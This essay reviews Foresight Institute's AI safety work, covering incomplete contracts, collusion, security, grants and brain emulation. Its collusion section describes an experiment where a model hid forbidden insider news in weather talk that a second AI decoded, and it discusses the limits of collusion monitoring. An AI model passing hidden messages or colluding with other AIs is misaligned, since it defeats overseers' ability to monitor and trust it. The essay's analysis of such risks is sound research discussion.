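In *Incomplete Contracts & AI Alignment*, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto considered whether to fit many AIs into existing human institutions, much as Miller proposes, instead of designing one perfect AI. Hadfield raised a deeper difficulty, which is that no contract can cover everything that might happen. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention it. In King's summary, Hadfield explained this with Adam Smith's idea that people ask themselves what an impartial spectator would think. An AI trained with rewards for moving boxes has, in effect, a contract with the same gaps, but it lacks this way of filling them.

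*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) proposed research on AI that can replicate how people connect an incomplete contract to the social rules around it. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) argued that those rules keep changing, so a fixed document such as a constitution can't supply them.

The book accepts much of this and expects that it will be difficult to build agents that feel the consequences of doing wrong. The objection is still a serious problem for the book's thesis, because it implies that contracts work partly through the parties' shared norms about how to read them. A defender could answer that norms of fair dealing require much less than shared values, since people of different religions trade every day. But somebody still has to give the AIs those norms, which is a smaller version of the problem the thesis was supposed to avoid.

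### Collusion and surveillance

Checks and balances among AIs fail if the AIs cooperate against people. The AI chapter describes an experiment in which De Witt and colleagues gave a model bad inside news about Microsoft, told it not to reveal the news, and allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked about the shares, the model wrote of clouds on the horizon. The remark was cryptic to human readers, but a second AI worked out the hidden news and changed its investment advice.

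One team at the July 2023 workshop studied collusion among agents. It considered which conditions might make collusion easier, such as private channels and lasting identities, and suggested testing them in simulations. Its possible remedies included adding agents to supervise the others, giving agents different goals, and replacing them regularly to prevent alliances. The team acknowledged that such measures could also block desirable cooperation, and that tools for detecting collusion are surveillance tools.

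That is awkward for a program whose cryptographers want to protect private communication. The book proposes a partial solution. The interested parties agree on standards, the developer runs the tests on its own computers, and a privacy-preserving network lets evaluators see the results but not the model. This could work for a property that someone can define in advance, but it wouldn't catch the message about clouds on the horizon unless the evaluators already suspected that remarks about the weather were a code.

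Even AIs that never cheat could leave people badly off. The authors rely on comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything still gains by specializing and trading with others. The principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. Every trade could be voluntary in the slow disaster that Critch fears, where the economy stops depending on people.

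### Miller's forecast of automated attacks

In 2021 Miller predicted that automated AI hacking tools would soon be testing every system constantly. Thieves attack cryptocurrency systems all the time because there is so much money in them, so weak systems fail quickly and those that remain are the most secure. Miller hoped that secure designs might finally prevail if all software faced the same pressure.

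The security chapter explains why they haven't won so far. A small company can ignore security while attackers are busy with bigger targets, and by the time it is big enough to attract them, it can afford to manage the problem without fixing it. Constant automated attacks would end that early protection. The chapter also acknowledges that the attacks might destroy so much software so quickly that the world would struggle to rebuild on better foundations.

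The authors thought the first half of the forecast was already coming true. They wrote that the winning system in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities without human help. In the invitation to Foresight Institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop* in July 2026, the organizers wrote that AI development was "outpacing our defenses" and that traditional security couldn't match the speed and scale of the attacks, but they gave no figures.

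The second half looks less likely. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, hackers allegedly linked to Russian intelligence planted corrupted software in the networks of thousands of companies and several US government departments. The authors think the world reacted weakly to such attacks, and they expect the next big breach to prompt more work on the same techniques that failed. Miller's selection process also requires insecure systems to disappear. A cryptocurrency project that loses its customers' coins may well fail, but an ordinary company restores its backups, installs a patch and keeps the same design.

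### From blockchains to AI

Foresight Institute's interest in AI safety predates the group. The institute held yearly strategy meetings from 2017 to 2019 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. But the 2021 program focused on other topics. Only two of the 30 talks in King's report concern AI safety: Hadfield's, and one by Zhu Xiaohu of the Center for Safe AGI on what happens when a machine's understanding of reality changes. The introduction and a talk by Peter Norvig of Google touch on AI risk, though Norvig worried more about unintended effects, such as cheap surveillance, than about robots taking over. About a third of the talks deal with blockchains and the businesses built on them, and two are about aliens.

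By July 2023 the balance had changed. Sixty people met for two days at the Internet Archive in San Francisco, and the speakers included Jan Leike, who described OpenAI's plan to build an automated alignment researcher. Participants formed seven project teams and voted for three winners:

- software that turns text, podcasts and videos into maps of an argument
- a personal AI assistant that protects its user's privacy
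- the project on collusion

Only the collusion project was mainly about AIs acting against people. The other four teams worked on better governance, formal definitions of the boundaries between individuals, secure online identities, and positive visions of AI.

The title of the next workshop, as given on its page, Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024), includes AGI and "multipolar scenarios", which are futures with many powerful AI systems and actors, none of which dominates. The presenters included staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, and nearly all of the 22 listed talks were about AI. Two were about protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. This security work is useful, but it fits the founding thesis imperfectly because guarding the weights keeps power with the few companies that own the best models, as well as keeping dangerous models away from criminals.

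The group also has a map of its field, the Secure AI tech tree, which catalogs techniques, their problems and possible solutions. Andrew Trask, who founded the privacy organization OpenMined and works at DeepMind, gave a talk on it titled *It's Time to Harvest the Secure AI Tech Tree*. He observed that the solution to a problem on one branch almost always comes from combining that branch with another, and that these combinations are unfinished in the tree.

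An idea of Trask's in the AI chapter shows why. Alice encrypts her model and sends it to Bob, who trains it on his data without being able to read it. She decrypts the result, encrypts it again with a new key and sends it to Carol. The encryption protects Alice's model but doesn't prove that Bob used real data. For that, Alice needs something like a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. The finished model may still have memorized some of Bob's records, which calls for a third technique. The costs add up, and the chapter describes large-scale use of such methods as prohibitively expensive. Trask thought incentives were the last major hurdle, which was more or less Miller's complaint in 2021.

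About 80 people were due to attend the most recent workshop, in Berlin on July 18 and 19, 2026, and vote on which project would win a $10,000 prize. Foresight Institute listed three subjects: AI that defends software, private AI, and decentralized, cooperative AI. The defensive systems would look for vulnerabilities and write formal proofs. Automating the proofs could reduce the main cost of developing software like seL4, although people would still have to state correctly what each proof should guarantee. Pascal Berrang spoke on using zero-knowledge proofs to verify safety properties, and Ben Hagag spoke on evaluating the security of several AIs working together.

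### The grants

The institute launched its AI safety grants in August 2023. The grants cover three areas: cryptography and security for AI, safe multipolar scenarios, and neurotechnology. The first two come directly from the group. The program soon received more than 50 applications, and the institute announced the first two awards that autumn.

Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö received $52,682 for Aintelope, a simulation of cooperating agents with a model of human emotions. They planned to use it to study how values form, and the grant was announced before there were results. The project, or at least its name, still existed in 2026, when Gunnar Zarncke of a nonprofit called Aintelope was among the speakers and contributors in Berlin.

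Keenan Pepper, then at Salesforce, received $70,000 to build virtual worlds in which the AI agents are part of the environment and other agents can affect how they think. He had proposed this research at the July workshop, so it is one of the clearer cases of an idea going from a Foresight event to a Foresight grant. His main goal was to reproduce the results of *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The paper's programs read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will too. Two such programs in Alice and Bob's positions would both share without a deposit. But people wrote those programs by hand in a formal logic, and nobody can read a trained neural network in the same way. Pepper wanted to find out whether trained networks could also cooperate this way, a direct test of the book's hopes for transparent agents.

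The grants now run through the AI Nodes, hubs in San Francisco and Berlin that offer money, office space and computing power. Foresight Institute justifies them with the founding thesis, arguing that AI is concentrating computing power, talent and decisions in too few hands. Typical grants in the 2026 call are $30,000 to $100,000, and the institute strongly prefers applicants who will work at a hub in person. The call has three layers: local computing, coordination and accountability, and science that relies on AI. The institute judges projects on the existential-risk criterion and on whether they can make real progress within one to three years.

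Local computing, on machines that individuals or communities own and control, would make people less dependent on a few AI companies, as the thesis recommends. It would also let anyone, including an attacker, run an open model where no company can monitor its use. Local computing would therefore make the world safer only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

The coordination layer includes AI insurance, which could supply the incentive that Miller and Trask found missing. An insurer that must pay for the damage an AI system causes has a reason to inspect the system and charge careless developers more. A developer that can prove its software is secure would save money by doing so. The institute plans to give smaller grants in this area than in most others.

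## Neurotechnology and the case for brain emulation

The 2023 grants also fund neurotechnology, on the theory that a computer model of a human brain might be a safer form of advanced AI. Most of the neurotechnology group's discussions are less speculative, and some are medical.

Brain-computer interfaces carry signals between a brain and a computer. In a talk that Duettmann and colleagues summarize, Rob Luke of the company AE Studio described implanted interfaces, in which sensors in the brain measure signals from neurons and a computer uses AI to decode them. A paralyzed person can then move a cursor by trying to move a hand. Foresight Institute also has a recording of Alan Mardinly, of the company Science, discussing "biohybrid" interfaces, which combine electronics with living neurons.

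Brett Kagan's company, Cortical Labs, grows neurons on a chip that stimulates them and records their responses. In 2022 his team reported that such neurons got better at the video game Pong when they received a predictable signal after each hit and random noise after each miss. Foresight Institute's summary of his seminar describes research on brain cells in a dish as a way to study intelligence experimentally.

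Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania aimed to simulate something bigger, the entire nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimeter long. He told the group that researchers would need a list of its parts and a description of what each neuron does. Bobby Kasthuri of the University of Chicago has spoken about producing such parts lists on an industrial scale by mapping the wiring of larger brains.

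### What counts as an emulation

Whole brain emulation means running a software model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its behavior. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, set out how it might work in a 2008 roadmap. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation reproduces the brain's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail.

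Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer very well, but if you ask about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

Lo-fi uploading means approximating a mind from recordings of behavior or coarse brain data, without a full map of the brain. The 2023 grant text's example is filming a laboratory mouse for its whole life and training a model on the video. The result would be a simulation by the roadmap's standard. A brain-computer interface copies nothing, since the person's brain still does the thinking. AI inspired by the brain borrows a general principle, such as how attention works, but doesn't reproduce any particular person.

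### From a living brain to a running model

Researchers have to record a brain's activity before they map its wiring, because mapping destroys the brain. Electrodes can detect each electrical pulse, but only in a few thousand neurons at a time. Microscopes can film up to a million neurons that scientists have engineered to glow when active, though usually too slowly to catch every pulse.

To map the wiring, researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Dyes can then mark particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't distinguish.

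The next step is to fit a model. One of the simplest treats each neuron as a voltage V that incoming pulses push up or down:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the signal arriving from neuron 1, and w₁ is the strength of that connection, which is negative if neuron 1 inhibits this one. Without input, V drifts back to its resting value V₀ at a speed set by τ. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The wiring map shows which connections exist, and the recordings help researchers choose τ and the weights.

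Recordings alone often don't show which neurons drive which. If neurons A and B always fire together, A may be driving B, B may be driving A, or a third neuron may be driving both. Switching A on with a pulse of light and watching B helps to distinguish these possibilities. The title of Kording's seminar refers to such "causal perturbations".

The wiring doesn't settle the matter either. At the institute's 2023 workshop on emulation, Barry Bentley reported that in the worm, synapses directly connect only about 1% of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated. Some of the other pairs presumably influence each other through neurons in between, but Bentley argued that chemical signals outside the synapses also matter, and a wiring map leaves those out.

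Finally, researchers test whether the model predicts activity they didn't use to fit it, and whether it behaves like the animal when they connect it to a simulated body.

### From 300 neurons to 86 billion

The table draws on Zanichelli and colleagues and on Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by the report's project lead.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Best recording of single neurons | What models do |
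|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | About ten complete maps | Half the neurons, for minutes | Reproduce basic movement |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for a male and a female brain | Tens of thousands | Reproduce parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimeter, partly checked | About a million | Cover single regions |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimeter, with 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny areas, in patients | Run simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

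The worm C. elegans shows that a wiring map isn't enough to emulate a brain. Scientists published the first map of its nervous system in 1986, and there is still no faithful emulation. A freely crawling worm twists so much that researchers lose track of its neurons under the microscope, and they record fewer than a third of them at once.

The fly model, which a Berkeley group published in 2024, uses the real wiring of the whole brain. When the researchers fed a sugar signal into its taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But they had silenced most of the brain so it wouldn't interfere, and the model can't fly, court or learn. Philip Shiu, who worked on it, has since given a talk for the institute on adding a body to the model.

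In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China ran a human-scale simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of normal speed. The team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan a million times too coarse to show single cells. The simulation was an impressive test of computers, but it contained almost none of the information that makes one brain different from another.

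### Could emulation arrive in time?

In the 2023 grant text, Duettmann and colleagues argue that emulation and lo-fi uploading might be sped up enough to change the order in which technologies arrive, an approach called differential technology development. They argue that software built directly from a human brain would be aligned with humans, and that its presence would reduce the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours. The benefit to AI safety depends on both the speed-up and the alignment.

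Timing is the weakest step in the argument. The strategy in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) depends on AGI not arriving too soon. One speaker at the workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome, thought an upload was possible within five years. A year later, participants at the next workshop estimated ten years and $2 billion to $4 billion. Schons now suggests the late 2040s and tens of billions of dollars, and says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He took up the subject mainly to reduce the risks from AI, but is now less sure of that motive because AI has advanced so fast.

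The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that AGI will probably arrive in five to ten years, long before any human emulation.

AI also speeds up brain mapping. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that correcting the map of a single mouse brain by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google's tracing software PATHFINDER has since cut that labor by a factor of about 80, and Schons thinks a whole mouse map might now take five years and $100 million. However, he doubts that the whole process will speed up as much, since much of it is slow physical work on tissue. The 2026 essay estimates that even with superintelligent help and $10 billion of equipment, a human emulation would take at least six months and more likely over a year. AI would therefore help most only after the time when emulation was supposed to matter.

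Lo-fi uploading could be quicker. The 2024 participants estimated in their comparison of approaches that a human version would take seven years, but the working group on lo-fi uploading allowed up to 20 years for a comprehensive model.

Emulation could still come in time if governments halted AI development first. The 2026 essay estimates what money spent now would add in that case. Suppose a moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and an emulation takes T months to build. Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the moratorium would have collapsed in that gap, and the probability of that is about

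h · Δ · e^(−hT)

which is highest when h = 1/T. The essay guesses that $100 million would save 0.3 months out of 12, which gives 0.9% at best, and it uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure. It then allows a 1% chance of a world with such a moratorium in which emulations are useful, and a 10-point reduction in existential risk if they arrive in time. Multiplying 0.003 by 0.01 by 0.1 gives three in a million. These inputs are guesses, and anyone who thinks a moratorium ten times likelier should multiply the answer by ten. The essay also finds that the first $10 million would do about five times as much good per dollar, which is a more favorable result for a small funder.

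### Would an emulated person be safe?

The appeal of emulation is that nobody would have to write down human values. Maria Avramidou of Oxford made this point at the 2024 workshop, according to *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024). Another group there described emulations as potentially "aligned by default".

But people often harm each other, and a faithful copy of a cruel person would be cruel. A defender can answer that we would choose someone trustworthy to copy, but Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains without preserving anyone's personality, so we may not be able to copy one trusted person.

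Avramidou's talk was mainly about value drift, her term for the problem that even good values could change. Emulations that copy themselves are subject to natural selection. If one emulation in a hundred is willing to copy itself freely and its line doubles every month, while the other 99 refuse, its copies are the majority after seven months, even if none of the original hundred changes its mind. Avramidou proposed shaping the environment so that selection favors cooperation with humans. At the 2023 workshop, the economist Robin Hanson described a less reassuring environment, in which most emulations are copies of the most productive people and work long hours for subsistence wages.

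Errors in the copy are another danger. Most current models keep the connections between neurons fixed, so they can't learn. To last longer than minutes, an emulation would need the rules by which those connections change, and these rules depend on poorly understood chemistry. Antidepressants and lack of sleep alter people's moods and memories through that chemistry. According to the 2026 essay, an upload with slightly wrong rules might be "effectively drunk or insane".

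Careful testing could catch some of these errors, but changes in character may take months to appear. The tests would also be experiments on something that may be able to suffer. Robert Long of the Center for AI Safety argued in 2023 that emulations are an easy case for moral concern because they are so much like us.

Lo-fi uploads are harder to trust than detailed emulations because a model that has only learned to imitate behavior may behave unpredictably in situations its training didn't cover. The situations that matter most here would be new. Rao reports that the 2024 group on detailed emulation considered its own approach safer for AI than the lo-fi one.

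People have long experience of judging other people and very little of judging artificial minds, which counts in favor of emulation. This advantage is weaker when an emulated person can be copied, edited, and run faster than their overseers can think.

### What would arriving first change?

A trustworthy emulation wouldn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, so it would have to compete with that AI or help people control it. Both depend on cost. Jacob Cannell argued at the 2023 workshop that emulation must cost no more than AGI to be economically viable.

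The 2026 essay estimates that one human emulation would need about 20,000 top-end, H100-class AI chips, mainly to hold the state of all its synapses in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, that is $40,000 an hour. If the emulation ran at five times human speed, an hour of its thinking would cost $8,000, or 40 times the $200 an hour the essay gives for a senior professional. The same chips could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. Engineers might compress an emulation into a much smaller network, but nobody knows whether the person's values would survive.

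Some 2024 participants hoped for a "singleton" emulation, meaning one that dominates all other systems, that could compete with AGI. That outcome would conflict with the aim of the institute's AI group, which works to prevent any single system from dominating.

A less demanding use would be to study a single emulation to learn about human values. According to the essay, however, researchers can already interview living people, and language models contain a good deal of information about what people value. An emulation could still show how values form inside a brain, which interviews can't, but again this would help only if the emulation came early enough to influence the design of AI.

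The research could also help someone build brain-like AI before anyone emulates a person. A developer needs only to understand how the brain learns to make a useful algorithm, but an emulation also requires a complete scan, so partial success would help AI developers first. Participants raised this worry in 2023, and Lisa Thiergart, then at the alignment training program SERI MATS, stressed the need to keep some technical insights confidential. The 2026 essay estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience now contributes little to AI progress. The estimate is very rough, since it comes from an appendix written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds for the risk to be a strong reason against the research.

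### Interfaces and lessons from neuroscience

Interfaces could be useful even without brain emulation, because people with better access to computers, or with greater intelligence, might keep up with AI and have a better chance of solving alignment. The 2024 participants noted that these people could also build dangerous AI faster. They estimated that a high-bandwidth interface would cost more than $1 billion and take more than five years to develop.

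Medical work shows that enhancement is far off. E.J. Chichilnisky of Stanford told the 2024 workshop that current retinal implants are ineffective. The retina contains many types of cell, each sending its own kind of signal to the brain, and an implant has to reproduce those signals. Jan Kirchner of OpenAI also doubted the larger strategy, and warned that people with a direct connection to AI might still be at risk from it.

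The cheapest proposal is to use neuroscience to guide the design of ordinary AI. Diogo de Lucena of AE Studio described networks trained to predict their own internal states, an idea from a theory that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. The networks became simpler, which might make them easier for other agents to predict and cooperate with. A 2024 working group asked for $1 million over three years to combine this with agents that have something like bodily needs, and to test whether they avoid harming others. An AI could, however, learn to understand people's feelings without caring about them, which would make it better at manipulation. The benefit is also less certain than that of successful emulation, because copying a few of the brain's mechanisms doesn't also copy human values. But researchers can test the idea on existing models and learn within a few years whether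 it helps.

### The workshops and what came of them

About thirty researchers attended the first workshop, near Oxford in May 2023, with Sandberg and Duettmann in the chair. They voted development grants to three projects:

- $3,000 for a survey of methods for imaging neurons, to pay for a follow-up meeting
- $2,000 for a plan to upload the simplest possible set of neurons and check that a memory had survived
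- $1,000 for a map of how brain-computer interfaces might reduce the risk from AI

These sums were enough to write a plan but not to carry it out. The team with the simple set of neurons estimated that its experiment would cost at least $550,000. A more ambitious proposal, for about $10 million, was to record a mouse's life on video, train a virtual twin, and compare the twin with the real mouse on tasks new to both.

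Foresight Institute planned to publish an updated roadmap at its 2024 workshop, but when about 60 people met in Berkeley that May, a working group estimated that it still needed a few months. The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues now serves much of the roadmap's purpose. The Fieldcrest Foundation, not the Foresight Institute, funded the report, although three of the five authors took part in the Berkeley workshop.

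Three researchers with AI safety grants presented their work in Berkeley. Catalin Mitelut of New York University was modeling rodent behavior and planned a kind of Turing test to see whether a digital copy could pass for the animal. Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey was trying to grow a model brain in software from a single virtual cell, imitating biological development. Logan Collins of Washington University was developing a way to scan expanded tissue with X-rays.

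Collins estimated in 2023 that one X-ray facility could image a human brain in about a year. He assumed a 300-nanometer pixel in tissue expanded fourfold, which corresponds to 75 nanometers in the original brain. According to the 2026 essay, resolving individual synapses requires roughly 15 nanometers, which is five times finer in each dimension and means 125 times as many measurements. Collins acknowledged that tracing neurons might require longer imaging. By the 2024 workshop, he and his colleagues had written a preprint comparing imaging methods. The preprint is the clearest result from the three grants, and the rest of what the grantees presented was mostly work in progress.

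The institute also announced a $1 million prize for a lo-fi emulation of a mouse brain. In its invitation to the next meeting, *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop*, the institute said it was administering the prize and giving $5 million a year in grants for neurotechnology and safe AI.

That meeting took place in San Francisco in October 2025. The speakers included Ed Boyden of MIT, whose laboratory invented expansion microscopy, and Viren Jain, who works on brain mapping at Google. Staff from the implant companies Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics also attended, as did Matthew Botvinick of Anthropic. Foresight Institute's *2025 BCI WBE AGI Workshop* lists 18 talks. Judging by the titles, seven were about interfaces or brain mapping, one was on "Implementing the WBE Roadmap", and one was on neuroscience for AI safety. The event page has recordings of the talks but does not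 list any winning projects. The rules barred participants from revealing who said what in the discussions.

Foresight Institute's 2026 call for proposals lists whole brain emulation among the science that should follow a good AI transition. In 2023, emulation was supposed to come first and make the transition safer. The new order fits the evidence on timing better.

The call's typical grants are far smaller than the roughly $100 million that emulating an insect-sized brain would cost. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the research behind the longer report, suggests uses for about $100,000, the top of the usual grant range, including benchmarks for brain models, a catalog of public data on one animal, and small trials of new instruments. A grantee could finish such work within the one to three years the institute allows.
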